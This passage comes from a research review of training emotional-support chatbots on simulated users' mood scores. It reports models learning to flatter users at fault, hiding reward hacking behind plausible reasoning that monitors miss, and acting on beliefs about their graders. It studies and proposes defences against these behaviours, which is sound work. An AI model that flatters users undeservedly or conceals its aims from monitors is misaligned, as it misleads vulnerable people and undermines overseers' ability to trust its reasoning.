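which exceeds 3 only when $a > 16/21 \approx 0.76$. A policy that is right 70% of the time does better by validating everyone. At 90%, sorting users earns an average of 4.0. The policy would then tell about 59 of the 66 users that they are blameless, whatever the facts, along with about 13 of the others. If reasoning improved the policy's accuracy from 70% to 90%, better insight would have created the incentive for unwarranted agreement.

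Reasoning may therefore change which exploits a policy tends to learn. A policy that replies without reasoning is more likely to learn habits that please most users a little, such as stock reassurance or friendly offers it cannot fulfil. One that reasons first can more easily tailor the exploit to each user, by praising whatever the user seems unsure about, attributing deep feelings to them, or agreeing only with those who want agreement. The two published conversations fit this pattern but are too few to establish it.

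Reasoning could also help a model resist social pressure. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted persuasion considerably better when their reasoning mode was on. A policy that reasons might therefore start out less likely to give in when a user insists they are right. But if giving in raises the mood score, training could weaken this resistance.

### Reasoning text as evidence of intent

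A developer who reads the policy's reasoning may catch some exploits but miss others. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the written reasoning, from implicit reward hacking, which is hidden by plausible but fabricated reasoning. In the case of the woman who stopped answering her sister's calls, the reasoning in explicit hacking might be "she wants me to blame her sister, so I will". In implicit hacking, it might be "she is hurt and needs to know that she matters", followed by the same reply.

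Flattery is probably hard to catch by reading a model's reasoning because it takes little planning. A policy needs only one sentence to tell a user they did nothing wrong. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal their intent when an exploit requires several steps of reasoning, but often don't when it is more direct. Another review, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), describes an experiment in which models disclosed their use of a hint in well under 20% of cases. Reinforcement learning on final answers made the models disclose it more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

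*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on rewards that conflicted with the stated task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. In another, the model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. In the third, the reward favoured code that passed some tests but failed others. A separate model then read the reasoning and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the stated task.

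On average, this monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward. In the word-limit task, some outputs were three times the permitted length even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. In the comparison task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response, and a stronger monitor did no better than a weak one. Yan and Hewitt conclude that models tend to reason about what is in their prompt while still learning to do what earns reward. They had not penalised the models for revealing anything, so a model's reasoning can differ from what it has learned even without pressure to hide an exploit.

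The reasoning of a model trained with RLVER could be even harder to interpret because its prompt already sets the goal of improving the friend's mood. The model would probably write about the friend's feelings whether it had learned to support people or to flatter them. A line such as "They need affirmation" in its reasoning is therefore weak evidence of why it praised the friend.

Yan and Hewitt partly solved the problem by having a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They tried several descriptions on the untrained model and kept the one that raised its reward most. They then trained new models with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor caught 85% of exploits, up from 18%, but it also wrongly flagged more outputs from models trained on the correct reward. The new models still exploited the reward in 79%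 of cases, down from 87%. For RLVER, the description alone might be useful. If it were "agree that the user is not at fault", the developers would know what to look for.

Larger models also act on beliefs about their graders more often than they write those beliefs down. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite work at Anthropic that detected signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. A small support policy may have no such beliefs, but we couldn't conclude that just because its reasoning never mentions a scorer.

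A model's reasoning can accurately record how it reached a reply and still mislead. In Howe and Carroll's study of motivated reasoning, a model that reasoned between tags, much as RLVER's policies do, twisted written principles to justify the behaviour it had learned in training. A support policy might likewise reason that Tom has had a terrible week, that a good friend takes his side, and that blaming Priya is therefore kind. It could have reached its reply through exactly these steps, but the reward would still have determined the conclusion.

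A more capable monitor helps with this problem. The reasoning that misled Howe and Carroll's small monitor misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in no more than two of about 60 cases. A developer could also have the monitor judge each reply with and without the reasoning, then examine the cases where the two verdicts differ.

Another approach is to test how the reasoning affects the reply. A developer could replace "they need affirmation" with "they need to know whether the idea was weak" and let the policy write the reply again. If it still praised the employee, the original sentence probably had little to do with the praise. Yan and Hewitt tried something similar by giving untrained models the reasoning of trained ones. In the word-limit task, ordinary reasoning listed so many topics to cover that it led to overlong answers about as often as reasoning that openly stated the aim. Reasoning in Tom's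 case could have a similar effect by listing everything Priya did and leaving out the late figures. A monitor looking only for stated bad intent would miss it.

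## Testing policies on users and judges they were not trained on

A policy's written reasoning is weak evidence of what it has learned, so a developer who suspects an exploit also needs to test its replies. One way is to have other simulators, other judges and human readers score them. These scores should also improve if the policy has learned to support people better. If it has instead learned which phrases DeepSeek-V3 overrates, the improvement should shrink when another model does the scoring.

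A lower score alone does not show this, because some scorers are stricter with everyone. The untrained model has to take the new test as well. If $s$ is a model's score on the original test and $s'$ its score on the new one, the share of the gain that remains is

$$\frac{s'_{\text{trained}} - s'_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

This is a rough measure, since ten points may mean more to one scorer than to another. A share well below 1 suggests that the policy had partly adapted to its original scorer. A share close to 1 is less informative, because two language models can make the same mistake, such as overrating "everything will be fine". Human readers should catch some of these mistakes, but many would also like the reply that tells the woman she is right to ignore her sister's calls. A test for that exploit therefore needs to include facts that make the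 pleasant reply wrong.

### Newer judges

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, tested RLVER as a baseline for their own training method. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges on three benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, SentientBench, is the SAGE test that Wang and colleagues used.

| Judge | Untrained Qwen | RLVER | Share of the original gain |
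|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (original test) | 13.3 | 79.2 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 50% |

At least half of the gain remains under every judge. With GPT-5.5, no conversation reached the maximum mood before or after training, but the share that ended in failure fell from 36% to 1%. The policy got better at keeping simulated users in the conversation, and models other than DeepSeek-V3 also score it higher for doing so.

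The rest of the gain may have come from exploiting DeepSeek-V3, or Huang and colleagues may have tested a different policy. They don't state whether they used the RLVER weights that Wang and colleagues released. They label another system in the comparison as their own reproduction, but not RLVER, which suggests they did. They also don't specify which of the four combinations of algorithm and format they tested. If it was PPO without reasoning, which scored 61.7 on the original test, the remaining shares would be 77%, 94% and 68%. Running all four released policies with both DeepSeek-V3 and a newer simulator would settle the question.

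DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge most closely related to the simulator used in training, gave the lowest of the three scores. This is some evidence against the idea that the policy had mainly learned to produce what DeepSeek models in general score highly, although the two versions may differ a great deal.

The other two benchmarks do not use the mood score. EQBench3 combines role-play with questions about transcripts. MICA's developers based their training on *EMPA* (2026), in which a separate judge tracks the user's needs to be understood, comforted and actively helped.

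| Judge | EQBench3, untrained | EQBench3, RLVER | EMPA, untrained | EMPA, RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 15.4 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 19.2 |

The differences on EQBench3 are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. On EMPA, RLVER improved on the untrained model only with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The EMPA index combines outcome, efficiency and stability, but the outcome score alone shows the same pattern. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it rose from 3.3 for the untrained model to 15.3 for RLVER, while it fell from 4.4 to 1.9 with Gemini and from 16.7 to 10.5 with GPT-5.5.

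So the gain carries over to new judges of mood much better than to tests of other things. This is consistent with a policy that learned to please users without meeting their needs, but also with one that learned a narrow but real skill, since RLVER's training never included analysing transcripts, for example.

Training on simulated users can transfer more widely than this. Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with turn-level credit on the user's emotion and relationship with the chatbot, and it gained 12.4 points on SAGE and 20.9% on EQBench3. MICA, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained on the three needs that EMPA tracks, scored between 79.0 and 83.5 on SentientBench in Huang and colleagues' tests. It beat RLVER by at least 17 points on the kind of score RLVER was trained on. These systems also assign credit differently from RLVER, so the comparison does not show that the choice of reward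 caused the higher scores.

### Human readers

Huang and colleagues also asked people to compare replies. They took 50 unfinished conversations between human users and chatbots, and had RLVER, MICA and their own system, CARE, each write the next reply. CARE rewards replies according to criteria written for each point in a conversation. Fifteen annotators with backgrounds in psychology each read 30 of the conversations and chose the best of the three replies, without knowing which system had written which.

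| System | Times chosen | Share | SentientBench score, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 224 | 51.5% | 91.4–98.9 |
| RLVER | 107 | 24.6% | 46.5–65.0 |
| MICA | 104 | 23.9% | 79.0–83.5 |

The annotators chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, even though MICA had raised simulated users' moods far more. This seems to show that a large difference in mood scores can mean nothing to people. However, when an annotator chose CARE, the study did not record which of the other two replies they liked better. If all 224 of these choices had gone to MICA in CARE's absence, MICA would have beaten RLVER with

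$$\frac{104 + 224}{435} \approx 75\%$$

of the choices. If they had all gone to RLVER, MICA would have received only 24%. The result is therefore compatible with a clear preference for either system.

Comparing single replies also leaves out much of what the mood score measures. The annotators saw one reply to another chatbot's conversation, whereas a mood score depends on up to eight or ten of the policy's own replies. MICA's training gives credit for delayed effects, which one reply cannot show. The person with the problem might also have chosen a different reply than the annotators did. CARE may have had an advantage, because the conversations came from the same collection as the human preferences used in its training. The untrained Qwen model was not among the choices, so the comparison cannot show whether RLVER's training had improved its replies.

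A study that did include the untrained model found an improvement. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied RLVER's method to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. The model's mood score on SAGE rose from 53.9 to 72.0. Three annotators, who did not know which system had taken part, then rated whole conversations from 100 scenarios that the policy had not seen in training. The average rating for overall support rose from 2.3 to 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The annotators agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

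This is the best evidence so far that training on mood scores produces an improvement people can see. But the annotators read conversations with simulated users. If a simulated user thanks the policy warmly for a weak reply, the conversation looks more successful than it would have been with a person. Huang and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the human users' messages came before the replies the annotators compared.

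Wei and colleagues also ran automated tests with other simulators and judges. On ESC-Eval, a test of emotional-support conversations, the average rating rose only from 2.39 to 2.49 out of 4. When the policy continued real support conversations, it chose the same strategy as the human supporter in 16.7% of cases, compared with 17.6% before training. It improved more on Zhu and colleagues' EIBench, where its score rose from −22.4 to −9.8. Zhu and colleagues had reached −4.9 by training the same base model on EIBench's own final outcomes. Training on mood scores therefore achieved about 70% of that gain, even though the policy had not been trained on EIBench.

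The gain on EIBench was uneven, and comforting people in distress was not where the policy improved most.

| Type of scene | Untrained | Trained with RLVER's method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a distressed user | −43.3 | −34.3 | +9.0 |
| Keeping a boundary under pressure | −21.4 | −2.6 | +18.9 |
| Repairing trust after a mistake | −35.9 | −14.7 | +21.2 |
| Building rapport | +14.6 | +12.8 | −1.8 |

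The gain was smaller in the scenes that call for comfort, even though RLVER's scenarios all involve emotional support. The policy may have learned what DeepSeek-V3 rates as comforting, which only partly matches what EIBench's simulator rates as comforting. Those scenes may also be harder to improve.

Wei and colleagues also published a conversation in which agreeing with the user backfired. The simulated user, a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner dismisses her work, complains that she waited three hours outside his studio and demands that the policy agree he is self-absorbed. The policy trained with RLVER's method tells her that she is right and that he ignored her by choice. She becomes angrier and leaves, and her mood score falls from 40 to 10. Her hidden intention is to have her work recognised and to reflect on what she expects from the relationship, so the simulator penalises the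 policy for taking her side. Wei and colleagues chose this example to show the advantages of their own method, and it does not show how the policy behaves when a user would welcome agreement.

### Users who press for validation

S K and colleagues tested RLVER with deliberately difficult users. Their benchmark has six types of adversarial user, including those who gaslight the chatbot, those who escalate, and those who press it for unconditional validation. The team ran 480 conversations with two RLVER policies and two untrained Qwen models, each with and without reasoning. Mistral-7B, a small open model from a different developer than Qwen, played the users and judged the replies. If the conversations were divided evenly, each of the eight combinations had 60, ten with each type of user.

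The PPO policy with reasoning averaged a final score of 0.963 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. None of the PPO policy's conversations collapsed. Reasoning raised scores only for models trained with RLVER, which suggests that the training changed how the models used their reasoning as well as how they replied. The team's emotional consistency score, which measures whether a model keeps track of the user's emotional state, hardly differed between models.

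The rule for users who press for validation shows what the high score can establish. A reply that gives in to the pressure raises the score by 3 points out of 100. A reply that honestly validates the user's feelings raises it by 10. Starting from 50, a policy that gives in on all eight turns ends at

$$50 + 8 \times 3 = 74,$$

while one that validates honestly reaches 100 after five turns. If the PPO policy had learned only to agree with everyone, it should have scored about 0.74 with these users. An average of 0.963 across all six types is therefore evidence against the simplest kind of flattery.

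It is weaker evidence against occasional flattery. Suppose that $h$ of the eight replies are honest and the others give in. The final score, before the program caps it at 100, is

$$50 + 10h + 3(8 - h) = 74 + 7h,$$

which passes 100 when $h = 4$. A policy that gives in on half of its turns therefore gets the same score as one that never does.

The policy could also have done poorly with one type of user despite its high average. If it had scored a perfect 1 with the other five types, its score with users who press for validation could have been as low as $6 \times 0.963 - 5 \approx 0.78$, barely above the score for giving in every time. The real scores were probably less extreme, but a developer would learn more from counting how often the policy gave in than from the average.

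The test also depends on Mistral-7B's ability to tell honest validation from giving in, and a reply such as "you have every right to be hurt, and he should have called" contains some of each. The rule gives more points for honesty, whereas RLVER's scripts favour agreement when users want to hear that they are not at fault.

### People who were in the wrong

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested whether RLVER's policies agree with people who are at fault. They used 1,000 of the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues had collected for ELEPHANT. In half of these posts, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model wrote one reply to each post. Two language models from different families then judged whether the reply endorsed the poster, meaning it cleared them of blame without naming any fault. In a check on 150 replies, the judges matched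 the human verdict in at least 96% of the cases where two human annotators agreed.

The team compared the released RLVER policies with the untrained Qwen model on posts by people who were at fault and had asked to be told so. The GRPO policy without reasoning endorsed these people more often than the untrained model, by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge and 5.6 according to the other. Both PPO policies also endorsed them more often. The GRPO policy with reasoning was unusable because about a fifth of its replies broke off before the end.

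The increase for the GRPO policy is small, and comparing finished models cannot show what caused it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also tested three other models trained for empathy, including MINT-4B. They had predicted that both MINT-4B and the RLVER GRPO policy would show the effect, but MINT-4B showed it under only one judge.

To find the cause, the team trained their own policies on RLVER's scenarios using GRPO, with a newer Qwen model as the simulated user. They varied the share of users who privately want validation. In RLVER's own mix, 123 users (24.6%) want this, in the form of agreement or praise. The untrained model endorsed 34% of the authors who were at fault, and policies trained without validation-seeking users stayed between 34% and 36%. Each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points as scored by one judge and 4.4 as scored by the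 other.

Training on RLVER's mix of users therefore has a documented tendency to produce unwarranted agreement like that in the case of Tom and his late sales figures. S K and colleagues' high scores do not contradict this, because their rule rewards honesty and a policy can reach the maximum score even if it gives in on several turns.

The experiment also shows how the policies came to agree more. A policy could have learned to recognise users who want validation and agree only with them, or it could have become readier to agree with everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used signal-detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from its readiness to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of blameless authors that a model endorses and $F$ the share of authors at fault that it endorses. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the two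 measures are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

A higher $d'$ means that the model better separates blameless authors from those at fault, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses people more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% of the blameless authors and 34% of those at fault, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.69 and a $c$ of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0% to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46, as measured by one judge, while $d'$ did not fall. If $d'$ stayed constant, a drop of that size would raise the two endorsement rates to about 77% and 52%.

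The policies could therefore still tell who was at fault, but they took people's side more readily. This happened because they could not easily tell which users wanted validation. A user's opening message predicted the hidden intention with only 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. During training, endorsement also rose from 71% to 92% among users who wanted reflection or analysis. When the team told the policy each user's goal during training, the policy learned to treat users differently according to their goals. It then endorsed at least 96% of authors who stated that they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among the other authors, it endorsed those at fault less often than the untrained model did. This agrees with the therapy-talk experiments, in which notes on each user gave the policy a clear cue.

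Asking for honesty did little to protect people from flattery. Some posts ended with a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". When the post's author was at fault, training raised the endorsement rate by 11.1 percentage points with such a request and by 12.7 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Real users may therefore still be flattered after asking not to be.

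Standard tests did not detect the change. On EQ-Bench 3, the untrained model scored 50.3 and 15 trained policies scored between 48 and 58. Their scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seeking users. ELEPHANT's validation measure did not rise either, because it also counts warm replies that point out the author's fault. The flat EQ-Bench 3 results for RLVER in Huang and colleagues' study therefore do not show that training left its behaviour unchanged.

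These results come from single replies to English posts, but the policies were trained on conversations in Chinese. The models also weren't instructed to act as a friend. An RLVER policy with that instruction, facing a user who keeps pressing over several turns, might agree more often than it did here. The size of the effect varied between training runs, and the controlled experiment used mainly one base model and one simulator.

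### Conversations with real users

No published trial has had people in distress talk to a policy trained with RLVER's mood score. The annotators in these studies read conversations or single replies, and the Reddit users never saw the models' replies to their posts. The closest trial is Suh and colleagues' study of general-purpose assistants, in which 283 participants did not prefer an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator to the untrained one.

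A trial for emotional support would need to randomly assign people to the trained or the untrained model, ask how they felt right after the conversation and some weeks later, and record what they did about the problem they had brought. If users of the trained model felt better than the others at first but were no better off later, the policy would have learned to provide relief without lasting help. If they did not feel better at first, the simulated users' mood scores would have failed to predict how the model's replies affect real people.

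## Changing the reward and the simulator

A developer who finds that a policy flatters people can change what the reward measures, who does the scoring or how the simulated users behave. Researchers have tried or proposed changes of each kind, and several of these changes reduce the reward from a particular exploit. But few of the experiments test for the unwarranted agreement that RLVER's mix of users produces.

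### Fresh criteria for every reply

Huang and colleagues based CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution) on the idea that a person's needs change during a conversation. Someone may want reassurance at first, then help understanding what happened, then advice. CARE therefore writes a new rubric, or list of scoring criteria, before each reply.

The criteria fall into three groups. Cognitive empathy covers understanding the person's situation and helping them see it more clearly. Affective empathy covers recognising and validating their feelings, and proactive empathy covers helping them act. A language model, the rubric generator, reads the conversation so far, writes criteria for each group and gives each group a weight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scores the reply on every criterion. If group $d$ has weight $w_d$ and $n_d$ criteria, and the reply scores $s_{d,i}$ on criterion $i$, the reward is

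$$r = \sum_{d} w_d \, \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_{i=1}^{n_d} s_{d,i}, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1.$$

This reward replaces the mood score completely. In principle, it can favour an unwelcome remark, because cognitive empathy includes reframing how someone understands a problem. The next table applies the formula to two replies to Tom, who blames Priya even though he sent his own figures late. The scores are invented.

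| Reply to Tom | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Reward with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | Reward with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this is his fault | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Sympathy, plus a remark that the figures were late | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The candid reply wins easily when cognitive empathy has the highest weight, but loses narrowly when most of the weight is on feelings.

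The generator learns its weights in two stages. It first imitates 1,500 rubrics written by a language model. It then trains on 2,800 pairs of replies in which human annotators chose the better one, and gets a higher reward when its rubric scores that reply higher. After the first stage, cognitive empathy had the highest weight throughout the conversation. After the second, affective empathy had the highest weight until about turn eight. CARE's training conversations last eight turns, so affective empathy probably has the highest weight for nearly all of the policy's training. Human preferences sometimes favour unwarranted agreement, and a generator that learns from them could plausibly write criteria that reward it.

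The generator's rubrics also don't always match people's preferences. On 166 pairs not used in training, they scored the annotators' choice higher 59.4% of the time and the other reply higher 29.1% of the time, with ties in the rest. Because the generator reads only the conversation, it cannot require the policy to mention the late figures if Tom has left them out.

Huang and colleagues trained more policies after changing parts of the reward, and measured the simulated users' final mood on the SAGE benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. RLVER scored 46.5 on the same test.

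| Reward used in training | Score | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Equal weights for the three groups | 64.2 | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| Six fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1.3% | 41.3% |
| Generator without preference training | 28.2 | 10.7% | 62.0% |
| Scalar reward model | 22.9 | 1.3% | 65.0% |

Written criteria evidently don't help by themselves, since two of the versions that used them scored below RLVER. The scalar result of 22.9 is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues got it by putting MICA's reward model into RLVER's training procedure, but MICA scored 79.0 on the same test with its own procedure. The low score may therefore reflect a poor match between reward and procedure more than a general weakness of single-number rewards.

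Human readers also preferred the replies of the policy trained with CARE. Compared with RLVER, it used less paraphrasing and advice and more reappraisal, which can reduce distress when comfort alone does not. But none of the three benchmarks separately measures whether a policy tells people they are right when they are at fault.

Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. The risk arises because a policy that learns when someone is ready to reconsider a quarrel also learns when they are easiest to influence.

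Two other systems changed what the reward measures, with mixed results. *PERM* (2026) scores empathy from the perspectives of the supporter, the person seeking help and a bystander. More than 70% of participants in its user study preferred the resulting model, but mood scores apparently can fail to reflect improvements that people notice. In Huang and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, PERM hardly raised simulated users' moods (9.6, against 9.1 for the untrained model), although it raised the EQBench3 score from 42.5 to 49.1.

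By contrast, Kardia-R1 (2026), which uses a language model to score replies against a rubric, raised the mood score to 25.5, but its EQBench3 score fell to 28.8. Training with a rubric therefore does not guarantee broader emotional skill.

### How policies exploit written criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, studied this problem in medicine and science. The researchers trained policies with a single verifier, a language model that checked replies against a rubric. They then had three leading models from different families check the same replies.

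Weak verifiers gave credit that the stronger models withheld, and the policies exploited this more as training went on. Some verifiers accepted a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion. Others treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a remark that was only roughly on topic. In emotional support, a criterion might require the policy to acknowledge a man's fear about his father's biopsy and avoid predicting the result. A weak verifier could give full credit to "I know you're scared, but he'll be fine."

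Stronger verifiers greatly reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, and they did not solve the problem of a rubric that omits something important. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's replies had become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, a reply to Tom could score well on the rubric by acknowledging his feelings, asking about his week and suggesting a plan, and still blame Priya. A stronger verifier would not help unless the rubric had a criterion that covered the blame.

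CARE's gains held up when judges from other model families scored the conversations, which is evidence that the gains didn't come mainly from an error specific to its verifier. The result is weaker evidence about gaps in the criteria. Writing new criteria for each turn may reduce the reward for stock replies, but if the generator never includes a criterion for whether praise is deserved, the same gap remains in every turn.

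*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which is based on the probabilities that the policy assigns to text and needs no verifier. In the experiments, it detected when a policy training against a weak verifier had stopped improving. Each setting had only one training run. The stronger judges were also language models, so they may share some of the verifiers' mistakes.

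### Comparing replies with a reference

Another way to limit exploitation is to stop giving larger rewards for extreme scores. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained Echo-N1, they gave an empathetic reply a reward of 1 if a judge preferred it to a fixed reference reply, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and rated the references, and the team chose ones it had rated 3 out of 5. A reply full of extravagant praise therefore gets no more reward than one that is modestly better than the reference.

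Comparing replies with a reference slowed reward hacking but did not stop it. The policy began padding its replies after about 3,000 samples when the scalar reward model WorldPM scored them directly, and after about 4,000 when WorldPM made this comparison. Replacing a continuous score with a yes-or-no reward also delayed it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues had better results with a judge that reasons in writing before giving its verdict. With that judge, reward grew steadily without the sudden jump.

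Under this method, the policy still learns to agree with the user if the judge prefers "none of this is your fault" to a mediocre but honest reference reply.

### Penalising agreement

A more direct remedy is to lower the reward when the policy agrees without good reason. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried this with factual and political questions. For each question, they wrote two sets of evidence supporting opposite answers and added a user who always asserts the same answer, sometimes as a student and sometimes as a Nobel laureate. A good policy should follow the evidence and ignore the user's status.

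Let $b$ be the model's reply to the same evidence without any pressure, $y$ its reply under pressure, and $o$ the user's opinion. A small language model estimates the probability that one text implies another, $p_{\text{imp}}$, or contradicts it, $p_{\text{con}}$. For questions of opinion, the reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$R = w_1\,[1 - p_{\text{con}}(b,y)] + w_2\,p_{\text{imp}}(b,y) + w_3\,m\,[p_{\text{imp}}(b,y) - p_{\text{con}}(b,y)] - w_4\,[h(y) + p_{\text{imp}}(o,y)].$$

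The first term rewards keeping the same position under pressure, and the second rewards following the evidence. The third applies only when the evidence opposes the user ($m = 1$), and prevents the policy from giving a neutral answer to avoid disagreeing. The fourth penalizes agreement, where $h(y)$ is 1 if the reply hedges. Factual questions add a fifth term for correctness.

Mohsin and colleagues trained several models this way. On an outside test in which the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models they tested. The models still went along with the wrong answer 53% to 64% of the time. Removing the agreement penalty made one model much more likely to hedge or echo the user but barely changed the other measures.

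The results are less promising for emotional support. On ELEPHANT, the trained models scored 11 to 18 points better on validation and indirect language, but no better on accepting the user's framing or on moral sycophancy, which includes telling both sides of a conflict that they did nothing wrong. Those last two measures are the closest to the case of Tom and Priya. The improvement on validation might even be unwelcome, because that measure also counts appropriate warmth as sycophancy. In a separate test on questions of opinion, where the user was emotionally invested in an answer, one model kept its position in 93.1% of replies after training, compared with 93.4% before.

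The penalty could also discourage honest replies. It applies even when the user is right, although the terms for following the evidence offset it. It also treats hedging as a failure, but a policy that has only Tom's account may have good reason to say it cannot tell who was at fault.

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose penalising a policy for mirroring the user's emotion. They argue that adolescents learn to regulate their feelings partly by coping with manageable distress, and that constant validation may deprive them of this practice. Their reward is

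$$R = R_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sim}(E(x), E(y)) - \tau\big),$$

where $E$ turns the user's message $x$ and the reply $y$ into numerical representations of their sentiment, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how similar these are. They suggest $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, but present these values as a theoretical baseline. The paper contains no experiment with the penalty.

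The largest possible penalty with these values is $0.1 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.07$. If $R_{\text{helpful}}$ were RLVER's reward, that would equal seven mood points, less than a single well-received reply can add. A larger $\lambda$ would not solve the main problem, which is that the penalty measures similar emotion rather than unwarranted agreement. It could penalize "That sounds really painful," which has much the same tone as a sad message, but not "You're brilliant and your boss is a fool," which has a different tone.

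Jiao and colleagues recognise that their approach could make a chatbot seem cold, drive users away or miss acute distress. They therefore suggest a classifier that allows ordinary warmth in calm conversations and switches the chatbot to a more neutral style when the user is highly upset. This is meant to avoid reinforcing anxiety, but it withdraws warmth when many people most want it. Jiao and colleagues also call for safety rules that override the neutral style in a crisis.

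### Separating the user from the judge

In RLVER, the simulated user also scores the replies. The test systems for Echo-N1 and *EMPA* instead divide this work among three agents. An actor plays the user and is given the character and situation, but not the scoring criteria. A judge looks for evidence that a reply has helped or harmed the user, and a fixed rule converts its findings into numbers. A director, which takes no part in the dialogue, decides when to reveal a memory, make the actor more defensive or end the conversation.

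This design prevents the actor from simply acting out the scoring rules, as RLVER's simulated user acts out its script. But the separation is incomplete, because the director reads the judge's results before guiding the actor. If the judge wrongly scores a false reassurance as successful, the director may guide the actor as though the user felt better.

*EMPA* also scores whether a reply addresses what the user still needs. The user's state $P_t$ has a negative value for each unmet need: to be understood, comforted or helped to act. A reply's effect on the three needs is a vector $v_t$, and its score is

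$$\Delta E_t = v_t \cdot \frac{-P_t}{\lVert P_t \rVert}.$$

Suppose a user's state is $(-6, -8, 0)$, so the user most needs comfort and needs no help with acting. A reply that provides two units of comfort scores $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, while a forceful reply that provides three units of help with acting scores 0.

*EMPA* tested this measure by replacing 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The score fell in 81.6% of cases, by an average of 4.36 points. A simpler score rewarded the empty replies, rising by 1.65 on average. The paper describes this simpler score as a direct judge's verdict in one place and as a measure of strength without direction in another, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

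Empty phrases are easier to detect than agreement tailored to the user. In a second test, the team kept 251 replies the same but changed the users' needs and preferences, and the score fell in 72.5% of cases. They treat this as a strength, because good support should fit the person. But if a user's stated need is to hear that they are not at fault, a judge that doesn't also consider the facts may score agreement as progress.

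Both systems use this design for evaluation. Echo-N1's policy was trained with separate reward models, and neither paper compares training with joint roles to training with separate ones. It is plausible but unproven that separating the roles would reduce the exploits a policy learns.

### More realistic simulated users

Several projects in 2026 trained simulators to behave more like people. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a judge compares a simulated message with the one that a real user wrote in the same conversation. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated message does. The simulator's reward is

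$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 is there because earlier versions had learned to seem more human than the real users. When people had to pick the real user's message, they chose the simulated one 57% of the time in chat and 50% on Reddit. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so even with the cap, the chat simulator may have exaggerated some signs of being human.

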